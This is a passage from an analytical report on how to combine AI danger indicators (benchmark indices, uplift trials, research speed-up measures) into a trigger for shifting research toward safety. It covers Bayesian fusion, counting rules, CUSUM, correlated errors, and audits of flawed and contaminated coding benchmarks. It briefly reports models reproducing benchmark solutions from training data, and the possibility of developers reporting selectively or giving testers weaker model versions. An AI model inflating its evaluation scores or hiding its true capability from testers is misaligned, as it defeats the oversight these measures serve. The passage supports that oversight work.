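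The prior and *L*/*E* affect the choice of rule only through the product of the prior odds and *L*/*E*. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, all-of is best for priors a little below 1 percent, two-of-three for priors between about 3 and 22 percent, and any-of for priors between 43 and 91 percent. Two developers who have identical indicators and weigh misses and false alarms identically should therefore use different rules if one thinks the probability of danger is 10 percent and the other thinks it is 50 percent.

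People who disagree about whether one warning is enough may agree completely about the quality of the tests. They often disagree instead about how much harm a late shift would do, or about how likely the danger was before testing. More testing can narrow a disagreement about these priors, but not one about the harm.

### The Bayesian rule as a weighted index

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If π is the prior probability, *s*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ are the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of indicator *i*, and *u*ᵢ is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, the log-odds after the tests are

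$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i\left[u_i\ln\frac{s_i}{f_i} + (1-u_i)\ln\frac{1-s_i}{1-f_i}\right]$$

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived this rule for networks of sensors. Medical researchers have since used it to combine warning signs of sepsis in newborn babies, as *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) describes. For the three indicators here, with B, U and S each standing for 1 or 0, it simplifies to

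$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.80 + 3.58\,B + 3.35\,U + 2.58\,S$$

The developer shifts when the total exceeds ln(*E*/*L*). This is a composite index, a weighted sum compared with one threshold. The weights depend only on how good the indicators are. The prior sets the starting point and *E* and *L* set the threshold, so revising them doesn't require new weights.

B has the largest weight even though a crossing by U is stronger evidence. An indicator's weight is the difference between what it contributes when it crosses its threshold and what it contributes when it does not. U misses 40 percent of dangerous models, so the absence of a crossing is less informative for U than for B.

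The rule makes the best use of yes/no reports, but it can't recover the information those reports leave out. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a reading of B exactly at its threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The ratio is about 13 one standard deviation higher and about 110 two standard deviations higher. A developer that records only "crossed" multiplies the odds by 8 in all three cases. For a reading just under the threshold, the developer multiplies the odds by 0.22, even though the reading is mild evidence of danger.

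If a developer keeps the full readings, the Bayesian rule is still a weighted sum under the same bell-curve assumption. Each reading is measured in units of its own standard deviation and weighted by the distance between the safe and dangerous means, which is 2.12 for B, 1.90 for U and 1.56 for S. At the two-of-three rule's false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent, this index catches 90.4 percent of dangerous models, compared with 78.8 percent for two-of-three. This cuts the misses by more than half with no new tests. If dangerous models' readings vary more widely than those of safe models, the best rule is no longer a simple weighted sum, and the gain may be different.

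Abdelkader and colleagues describe a compromise in which each sensor reports one of several bands instead of a yes or no. A developer could use the bands "well below", "near", "above" and "far above" the threshold, which may be easier to write into a policy than a formula.

All of this assumes independent errors, and Bayesian fusion can go badly wrong without them. If two benchmark indices, each as good as B, draw on the same tasks and always agree, then both firing should multiply the odds by 8, the same as one firing. A developer that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 64, which raises a 20 percent prior to 94 percent instead of 67. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent reports by adding correlations between pairs, triples and larger groups of indicators. Three indicators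 require estimating four such correlations for dangerous models and another four for safe ones. Fourteen indicators require 16,369 for each, so in practice a developer has to assume some simple structure for the shared error.

### Choosing the weights

A developer that can't estimate the best weights may do nearly as well with equal ones. The classic evidence is from Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes compared expert judges with several weighted sums of the same information. In some, regression fitted the weights to known outcomes. In others, every variable had equal weight after conversion to a common scale, or random weights with only the direction of each variable fixed in advance. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, so 1 would be perfect:

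| What they predicted | Judges, on average | Random weights, on average | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

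Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every study, and did worse than regression only in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing variables and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. Regression needs perhaps 15 to 20 observations per variable before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. For an index of fourteen metrics, that would require 210 to 280 AI models whose true danger was known.

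The made-up indicators behave the same way. An index that weights the standardized readings of B, U and S equally catches 90.0 percent of dangerous models at a false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent. With the ideal weights, it catches 90.4 percent. Ideal weights therefore add less than half a percentage point, while keeping the scores instead of reducing them to yes or no adds about twelve. But an index that gives S four times the weight of each of the others catches only 68 percent, which is worse than a simple two-of-three vote. Equal weights also work well only if the indicators all measure the same danger.

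Dawes also considers outcomes that nobody can measure, such as how fulfilled a graduate student will be as a professional decades later. Dawes argues that equal weights can still be used there, because people know roughly which variables matter and in which direction. An AI developer is in a similar position with the danger level. Dawes' critics objected that a correlation ignores how much worse some errors are than others, and this objection is stronger for AI than it was for student admissions. Dawes replied that most such choices involve picking the best candidates from a group, so a good ranking is enough. But a developer deciding when to shift research toward safety isn't picking from a group, and an equally weighted index may rank its models correctly by danger without showing where on that ranking to act.

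Economists trying to predict currency crises face a similar problem, but they have many past crises to learn from. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, studied 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Each indicator, such as exports, stock prices or foreign reserves, gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. Kaminsky chose each threshold to minimize the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the sensitivity.

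Individually, the indicators missed most of the danger. The best of them was the real exchange rate, which shows how expensive a country's goods are relative to foreign ones. It signaled in only 27 percent of the months before currency crises, and in 4 percent of quiet months. Kaminsky therefore built four composites. The simplest counts the signals each month. Another counts extreme signals twice. A third counts every indicator that has signaled in the current month or the previous eight, and the last weights each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. Kaminsky converted each composite into a probability of crisis and scored it from 0 (perfect) to 2 (always completely wrong):

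| Forecast of currency crises | Error before crises | Error in quiet times |
|---|---|---|
| Average crisis rate only | 1.008 | 0.173 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.979 | 0.115 |
| Count of signals | 0.965 | 0.113 |
| Extreme signals count double | 0.980 | 0.114 |
| Count with nine-month memory | 0.944 | 0.121 |
| Weighted by noise-to-signal ratio | 0.862 | 0.110 |

The weighted composite had the smallest error in both columns, and its error before crises was about 11 percent lower than the plain count's. It also did best before banking crises. Doubling the extreme signals made the forecasts slightly worse, so finer information doesn't necessarily improve forecasts if its weights are arbitrary.

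The likelihood ratio of a signal is the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio. Kaminsky's index adds these likelihood ratios, whereas Bayes' rule for independent signals adds their logarithms, and an indicator that gives no signal adds nothing to the index. The index can therefore exaggerate the importance of a single precise indicator. The weights for B, U and S would be 8, 12 and 4.7, so U alone would score 12, almost the same as the 12.7 for B and S together. The Bayesian probability is 19 percent for U alone and 80 percent for B and S together.

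Kaminsky then tested the weighted composite on 1996 and 1997, years not used to choose the weights. Its estimated probability of a currency crisis in Thailand rose from 20 percent in 1995 to about 100 percent in 1997, when the crisis came. In Malaysia it rose to 70 percent. In Indonesia, which also had a crisis, it barely moved. Kaminsky notes that the indicators left out the finances of Indonesian companies, where the trouble seems to have started, and changing the weights can't make up for a missing indicator.

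Edison later found, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, that this kind of system anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that these included many false alarms and an inability to predict when a crisis would come, and that a standard regression model was only slightly better. An AI developer that weights its indicators by their record should therefore expect modest improvements even with dozens of past cases, and it has no past cases of the danger level itself.

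### Updating over time

A developer that tests every quarter can use each round's probability as the prior for the next only if the true state stays the same, but AI models keep getting stronger. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 20 percent and none of B, U and S fires for four rounds. The odds of danger fall to about one in 3.4 million. If all three fire in the fifth round, the calculated probability of danger is still only about 0.01 percent, because the developer is treating evidence about old models as evidence about the new one.

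The developer can fix this by allowing for change between rounds. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that the next model is the first to reach the danger level, the prior never falls below 5 percent. After the same four quiet rounds, three crossings would raise the probability to about 96 percent. The developer then has to estimate how soon a model is likely to reach the danger level, and could base that estimate partly on the trend in capability.

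CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from industrial quality control, avoids that estimate. It keeps a running score *W* that rises with evidence of danger and falls with evidence of safety but never drops below zero:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln \Lambda_t\right)$$

Λ is the likelihood ratio of the latest result, and the signal fires when *W* reaches a chosen limit. Because *W* can't fall below zero, a long safe period can't build up a negative score that later evidence would have to offset.

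Take S, the weakest of the three indicators, on its own. The logarithms are 1.54 for a crossing and −1.04 for silence, so a developer can very nearly reproduce them by adding 3 points when S fires and subtracting 2 when it doesn't. A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Rule | Average rounds between false alarms | Average rounds until it fires, once the danger is there |
|---|---|---|
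| S alone, first crossing | 7 | 1.4 |
| S alone, CUSUM with a limit of 6 | 51 | 3.4 |
| S alone, CUSUM with a limit of 9 | 285 | 5.6 |
| B, U and S, two-of-three in one round | 38 | 1.3 |

For S, each further tenfold increase in the time between false alarms adds about three rounds of delay. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the developer tests. With quarterly tests, a limit of 6 makes the signal fire about seven months later than a rule that catches the danger in the first round. With monthly tests, the delay would be less than three months, provided that the errors in each month's results are independent of those in earlier months. They mostly would not be if the developer repeated the same flawed test.

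The last row suggests that adding indicators is better than waiting. Two-of-three gives false alarms somewhat more often than S with a limit of 6, but it takes well under half as long to detect the danger. Waiting makes more sense for evidence that is easy to collect repeatedly, such as records of how much research staff delegate to AI. A simpler rule, which fires when S crosses its threshold twice in a row, performs almost identically to CUSUM with a limit of 6.

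Kaminsky's composite with a nine-month memory involves a similar trade-off. It had less error than the plain count before currency crises but more in quiet times. The number of signals also rose only slightly during the two years before a crisis, so a country could look fragile for a long time before anything happened. A developer might likewise see its indicators stay high for several rounds without being able to tell how much time it has left.

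### Where the likelihood ratios come from

The main objection to Bayesian fusion is that nobody has the numbers it needs. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that even for ordinary sensors, detection and false-alarm rates are often unknown in practice. It estimates each sensor's error rates by comparing its reports with the combined result from the others. This would be risky for AI indicators, because tests that share a flaw would agree with one another and all appear reliable.

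No model is known to have passed the danger level, so experts have to estimate the sensitivities and the prior. They may be overconfident, or may all rely on the same few published arguments. A probability of 0.797 calculated from such guesses can look much more precise than it is.

A counting rule can be used without knowing how well each sensor performs, which is partly why *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) recommends one. But a developer that adopts a counting rule is still acting as if certain numbers were true, and with the error rates of B, U and S one can work backward to find them. If the prior is 5 percent, any-of makes sense only if a miss is at least 44 times as bad as a false alarm. Two-of-three makes sense if a miss is between 1.5 and 16 times as bad. All-of makes sense only if a false alarm is nearly twice as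 bad as a miss, which few people worried about dangerous AI would accept if asked directly.

The Neyman–Pearson rule lets a developer avoid stating a prior or how bad each kind of error is. The developer sets the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate and catches as many dangerous models as it can within that limit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents the rule as a way around the Bayesian rule's need for these inputs. But the developer still needs some idea of the sensitivities to know which combinations of results are the strongest evidence. Choosing the false-alarm limit also involves a judgment about how bad false alarms are compared with missed dangerous models.

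This reply shows that counting rules have hidden assumptions, but not that experts can state those assumptions accurately, and wrong answers can change the decision. Suppose experts give every indicator a sensitivity of 0.50 instead of the figures used so far, with the prior still at 20 percent. Indicators that haven't crossed their thresholds then lower the probability by less. The probability after a crossing by U alone rises from 19 percent to 45, and after B alone it rises from 23 percent to 28. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, either crossing would now justify a shift. The disagreement hardly matters when two indicators cross, since every pair still gives at least 69 percent. A developer could run this check before testing and concentrate its experts' time on the results where their disagreement would change the decision.

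Asking different people for different numbers also helps. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use, in which officials and campaigners argued about ballistics while ballistics experts argued about public policy. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had the policymakers say what mattered (stopping an attacker, and avoiding serious injury and harm to bystanders) and had the experts rate each bullet on those points. With equal weights, they found a bullet that did better on all of them than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. For a safety-shift signal, evaluation specialists could estimate the likelihood ratios, while the company's leaders, or a regulator, decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

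*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes breaking the estimates into smaller pieces with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables leading into it. In its example of AI-assisted phishing, separate variables can represent how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, and how many attempts they can make. Benchmarks, red-team results and expert estimates each inform the variable they bear on, and new evidence updates the rest. A network can also represent shared error, for example by linking two test scores to the quality of the software that ran both tests. Experts may find the smaller questions easier to answer, but they have to answer more of them.

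Current work on AI thresholds still lacks many of these answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but finds less data on biological weapons. A key missing input, it says, is expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. For automated AI research, it proposes a simpler threshold based on how much overall AI progress has sped up.

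## Benchmark statistics: composite indices and correlated errors

Counting crossings and multiplying likelihood ratios both overstate the evidence when indicators share errors. Benchmarks are the cheapest and most plentiful indicators a developer has, but they are especially prone to shared errors because many take their tasks from the same public sources and the same few organizations often run them. Forty benchmarks therefore give a developer far fewer than forty independent measurements.

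### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI merges scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from item response theory, a technique examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Every AI model *m* has a capability *C*ₘ, and every benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

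$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent as capability rises from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same gain raises the expected score from 25 to 72 percent.

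Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. A model tested on two benchmarks links them, and a chain of such links can connect benchmarks that have no model in common. Suppose benchmarks P, Q and R all have a slope of 0.10. Model X scores 50 percent on P and 12 percent on Q. By the formula, X's capability equals P's difficulty and is 20 points below Q's, so Q is 20 points harder than P. Model Y was never tested on P, but it scores 50 percent on Q and 12 percent on R, so R is 20 points harder than Q and 40 points harder than P. An error in Q's difficulty would shift the estimates of both R's difficulty and Y's capability. The real index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so each estimate usually depends on many links.

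When a model scores close to 0 or 100 percent, the curve is almost flat and the benchmark can't separate it from weaker or stronger models. On ARC-AGI, a rise in a model's rating from 160 to 170 would lift its expected score only from about 96 percent to 99. Epoch AI therefore rates a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. Impossible tasks cause a similar problem at a lower score. If 15 percent of the tasks on a benchmark like ARC-AGI had no accepted solution, a model that solved all the others would score 85 percent, and the formula would rate it at about 154 however capable it was.

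Epoch AI gives each rating a 90 percent credible interval, but the interval omits some uncertainty that matters for a trigger. The fit treats each score's deviation from the curve as independent noise. If a developer's test set-up inflates every score for one of its models, that model's rating rises and the interval doesn't widen to account for the error. The scale is also relative, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that ratings may shift slightly as new data arrive, even for models with no new scores. A model could therefore cross a fixed threshold, or drop back below it, without being retested.

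The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. In 95 percent of the refits, the estimated yearly progress was within about 20 percent of the median. The composite index explained 85 percent of the variation in the length of tasks that METR found models could complete, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length, so an index that read five points too low would trigger the shift to safety research about one doubling time late.

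A developer may care more about whether progress has sped up than about a model's level. Ho and colleagues tested a detector that fits two straight lines to the best models' ratings and reports an acceleration if the later line is at least twice as steep. In simulated data where progress really doubled in speed, detection usually took two or three months. But when the speed had not changed, the detector still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent in the worst conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection could multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). On real data, the slope became 1.95 times as steep in April 2024, just short of the threshold. Any rule based on the slope of such an index, including Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, has to handle near misses like this.

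### What one number can hide

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may receive a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious limitation for a signal of when to shift research toward safety, because one dangerous skill may be enough to justify the shift.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case so far of a skill that a general index can miss. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at hacking with little effect on its rating. Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI to track this skill. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* used it to place Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three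 months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the same two models then substantially exceeded that trend.

Even in the specialized index, most benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI could therefore conclude that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but not in finding them. Saturation also hid the advance in exploitation at first. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people initially used to compare them, so they looked about equal until harder tests appeared.

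Epoch AI scales its domain indices so that they all rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. A domain index can therefore show a sudden jump, but not whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years.

A general capability score may also partly hide research skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large pattern in benchmark scores and a smaller, borderline significant one. Models high on the smaller pattern, many of them Claude models, are good at multi-step work with tools but worse at vision and mathematics. AI research involves a lot of multi-step coding, so these models could probably speed it up more than their general scores suggest.

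### Why benchmark scores agree

The case for a single index is that benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal component analysis to reduce the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three weighted sums that capture most of the differences between the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these sums predicted performance on more complex tasks better than formulas based on training compute or model size.

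Benchmarks with different labels can measure much the same thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. A developer that added one of these benchmarks to its signal would mostly be measuring general capability again, and might mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One component captured 79.4 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly attributes 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one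 factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component captured 95 percent of the variation across 23 cybersecurity tasks, though among only ten models.

Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of release dates, since nearly any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 percent to 59.6 percent. A developer comparing its latest model with one from the previous quarter can therefore expect its benchmarks to disagree more often than the reported correlations suggest.

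Individual pairs of benchmarks can also be almost uncorrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component captures 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, is 0.04. Some correlations in that study rest on as few as five models, so this low figure may be partly due to chance.

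It is still unclear how much a developer loses by using one number. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one general factor or three factors. With the linear methods that predicted best, three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores' total variance is 1. With decision-tree methods, the single factor did better. The benchmarks seem to contain some structure that one index misses, but it is small on average, and an average gives little information about a rare dangerous skill.

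### Shared ability and shared error

A trigger becomes less reliable when its indicators' errors correlate, and a table of scores can't show whether they do. High correlations between scores are not a problem in themselves, because accurate indicators of the same capability should agree, just as two accurate thermometers do.

Suppose the true levels of a group of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each test adds an independent error of 10. The correlation between any two tests is 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.80. Now suppose the true levels vary by only 10 points, each test has an error of 20, and the errors have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between scores is (100 + 300)/500, which is also 0.80. Yet averaging four tests leaves an error of 5 points in the first case and 18 in the second.

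Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of indicators. If *n* indicators are equally noisy and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Three indicators with an error correlation of 0.7 count as 3/2.4 = 1.25. However many more the developer adds, the number never exceeds 1/*r*, or 1.43. The earlier example of four indicators with mostly shared error had a correlation of 0.64, so they counted as 1.37.

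Measuring *r* requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows the true danger level, so nobody has measured *r* for indicators of it. The closest evidence comes from AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, then compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected count of fewer than one if they had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right.

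Kohli's panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best single judge on 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. Giving the better judges more weight, or using a standard method to estimate each judge's error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and independent panels in any of the datasets. For a developer, this suggests that a better formula for combining indicators can't make up for a lack of independent ones.

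### Four sources of shared error

Many evaluations use the same harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records the result. A fault in the harness can affect every benchmark that a developer runs through it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran coding tests through a public framework called Harbor. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its first large runs exposed several faults, which CAIS then helped to fix. However, using one harness makes models easier to compare. Epoch AI's scores have differed from those of other testers for the same model and benchmark, and it attributes this to differences in settings that testers often don't report.

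An AI grader can introduce shared errors even when the tasks are unrelated, as with the two Anthropic results that a Claude model judged. Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 AI judges to check product data and found that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Better graders may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

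Flawed and contaminated tasks are the best-documented source of correlated errors. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in public software, and each fix has to pass a set of tests. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024 with 500 problems, selected after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

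That amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed them all could score at most 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. The audit also found an error that raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce problem details or the original solution for some tasks. Rivals' models can therefore all score too high on the same benchmark for the same reason. SWE-bench Verified was one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, so these errors could also have affected their index.

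OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier coding benchmark, then audited it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 34.1 percent. Some tests rejected correct work, and others covered so little that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A developer that required both benchmarks to cross their thresholds would have had two indicators with much the same weakness, because both took their tasks from the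 history of existing software projects.

One organization may also supply many of the results. Several of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI come from OpenAI's reports on its models, and another, on exploiting digital contracts, comes from Anthropic. Epoch AI says that developers might report selectively, so it also runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards. The estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend drew partly on Anthropic's figures, but selective reporting is a less likely explanation because the estimate also used results from AISI. Independent testers can still depend on the developer for access. Some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic later gave to its partners. If a company gives every tester a weaker version, all their scores will understate what the stronger version can do,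 even if the tests share no tasks or software.

### What a shared flaw does to the three rules

The effective number describes averages, but for yes/no indicators it is easier to model the shared flaw directly. Suppose a flaw prevents all three earlier indicators, the benchmark index (B), uplift study (U) and speed-up measure (S), from firing in 15 percent of cases where the danger is present. Each keeps its overall sensitivity, so it must detect the danger more often in the other 85 percent. B, for example, fires in 0.80/0.85 = 94 percent of those cases. False alarms remain independent.

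| Rule | Sensitivity with independent errors | Sensitivity with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.976 | 0.847 |
| Two-of-three | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| All-of | 0.336 | 0.465 |

The any-of rule now misses about six times as many dangerous models, because it depends on one indicator catching what the others miss, which can't happen when all three fail together. The all-of rule improves because the indicators trigger together more often, though it still misses more than half of dangerous models. The two-of-three rule hardly changes, catching between 77.5 and 79.3 percent of them for any shared flaw up to 20 percent, the largest that B's sensitivity allows. This is a strong argument for two-of-three when a developer suspects a shared flaw but can't estimate its size.

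The flaw also makes the absence of warnings weaker evidence against danger. With a prior of 20 percent, the probability of danger when three indicators give no warning is 0.050 instead of 0.008. A developer should then still shift research toward safety if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with more than 121 times under the earlier calculation.

If only S fires, the probability of danger is 0.023, which is lower than if nothing fires. S firing shows that the flaw isn't suppressing the indicators, so the fact that B and U didn't fire is good evidence of safety. A developer shouldn't write this reversal into its policy, because few real flaws would suppress every indicator completely. But the reversal shows that likelihood ratios that assume independence can even rank results in the wrong order of danger.

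Contamination can have the opposite effect and make all the indicators cross their thresholds together on a safe model. Suppose this happens in 2 percent of safe rounds, each indicator keeps its overall false-alarm rate, and misses are independent again. The all-of rule's false-alarm rate rises from 0.00075 to 0.020, about 27 times as high, and the probability of danger after three crossings falls from 0.991 to 0.81. Three crossings are therefore much weaker evidence of danger if one contaminated source could have caused them all.

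### Which extra indicators help most

The most useful indicators to add are those whose errors have different causes from the errors in the indicators a developer already has. Three equally noisy indicators with an error correlation of 0.7 are worth only 1.25 independent ones, and adding a fourth with the same correlation raises this to just 1.29. Adding a fourth with independent errors raises it to 2.25, if the developer weights it properly. Even an independent indicator with twice the noise (measured by standard deviation) would raise it to 1.50, about six times the gain from another correlated one.

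The same holds for counting rules. Under the 15 percent flaw, a rule that fires if any of B, U and S crosses its threshold has a sensitivity of 0.847. Adding a fourth indicator that has a sensitivity of 0.80 but shares the flaw raises the rule's sensitivity to 0.850, and no number of similar additions can raise it above 0.85. Adding one that has a sensitivity of only 0.50 but is free of the flaw raises it to 0.924. If the two indicators have equal false-alarm rates, either addition causes the same number of extra false alarms.

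Developers should be careful about counting predicted scores as new indicators. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates missing benchmark scores from the available ones, in a table of models and benchmarks that is 76.7 percent empty. This can save testing time, but the estimates inherit errors from the scores used to make them. Splitting a benchmark has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that dividing one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding any new questions.

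A low correlation with existing scores doesn't make an indicator useful. Random numbers would have independent errors but contain no information about danger. A developer can look for shared error by changing one part of a test at a time, for example by running the same tasks through another harness, having people regrade a sample of the AI grader's decisions, or comparing public tasks with similar private ones. If several indicators move together when only the harness changes, they should count as little more than one.

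Another public coding benchmark is likely to add much less to the combined signal than private tasks that outside experts write, run and grade. Uplift studies are often noisy, but one can add even more than those private tasks if its participants, tasks and graders all differ from those behind the benchmark results.

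## Controlled trials: what uplift studies add and how noisy they are

Some uplift studies are randomized trials, in which researchers assign AI help to people or tasks at random. The results reflect the time people lose to bad suggestions and the mistakes they fail to notice. Uplift was lower than experts had forecast in two prominent trials, one of programmers and one of beginners in a biology laboratory.

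### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

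The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They caution that several are specific to the setting, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects they knew well and had to meet high quality standards.

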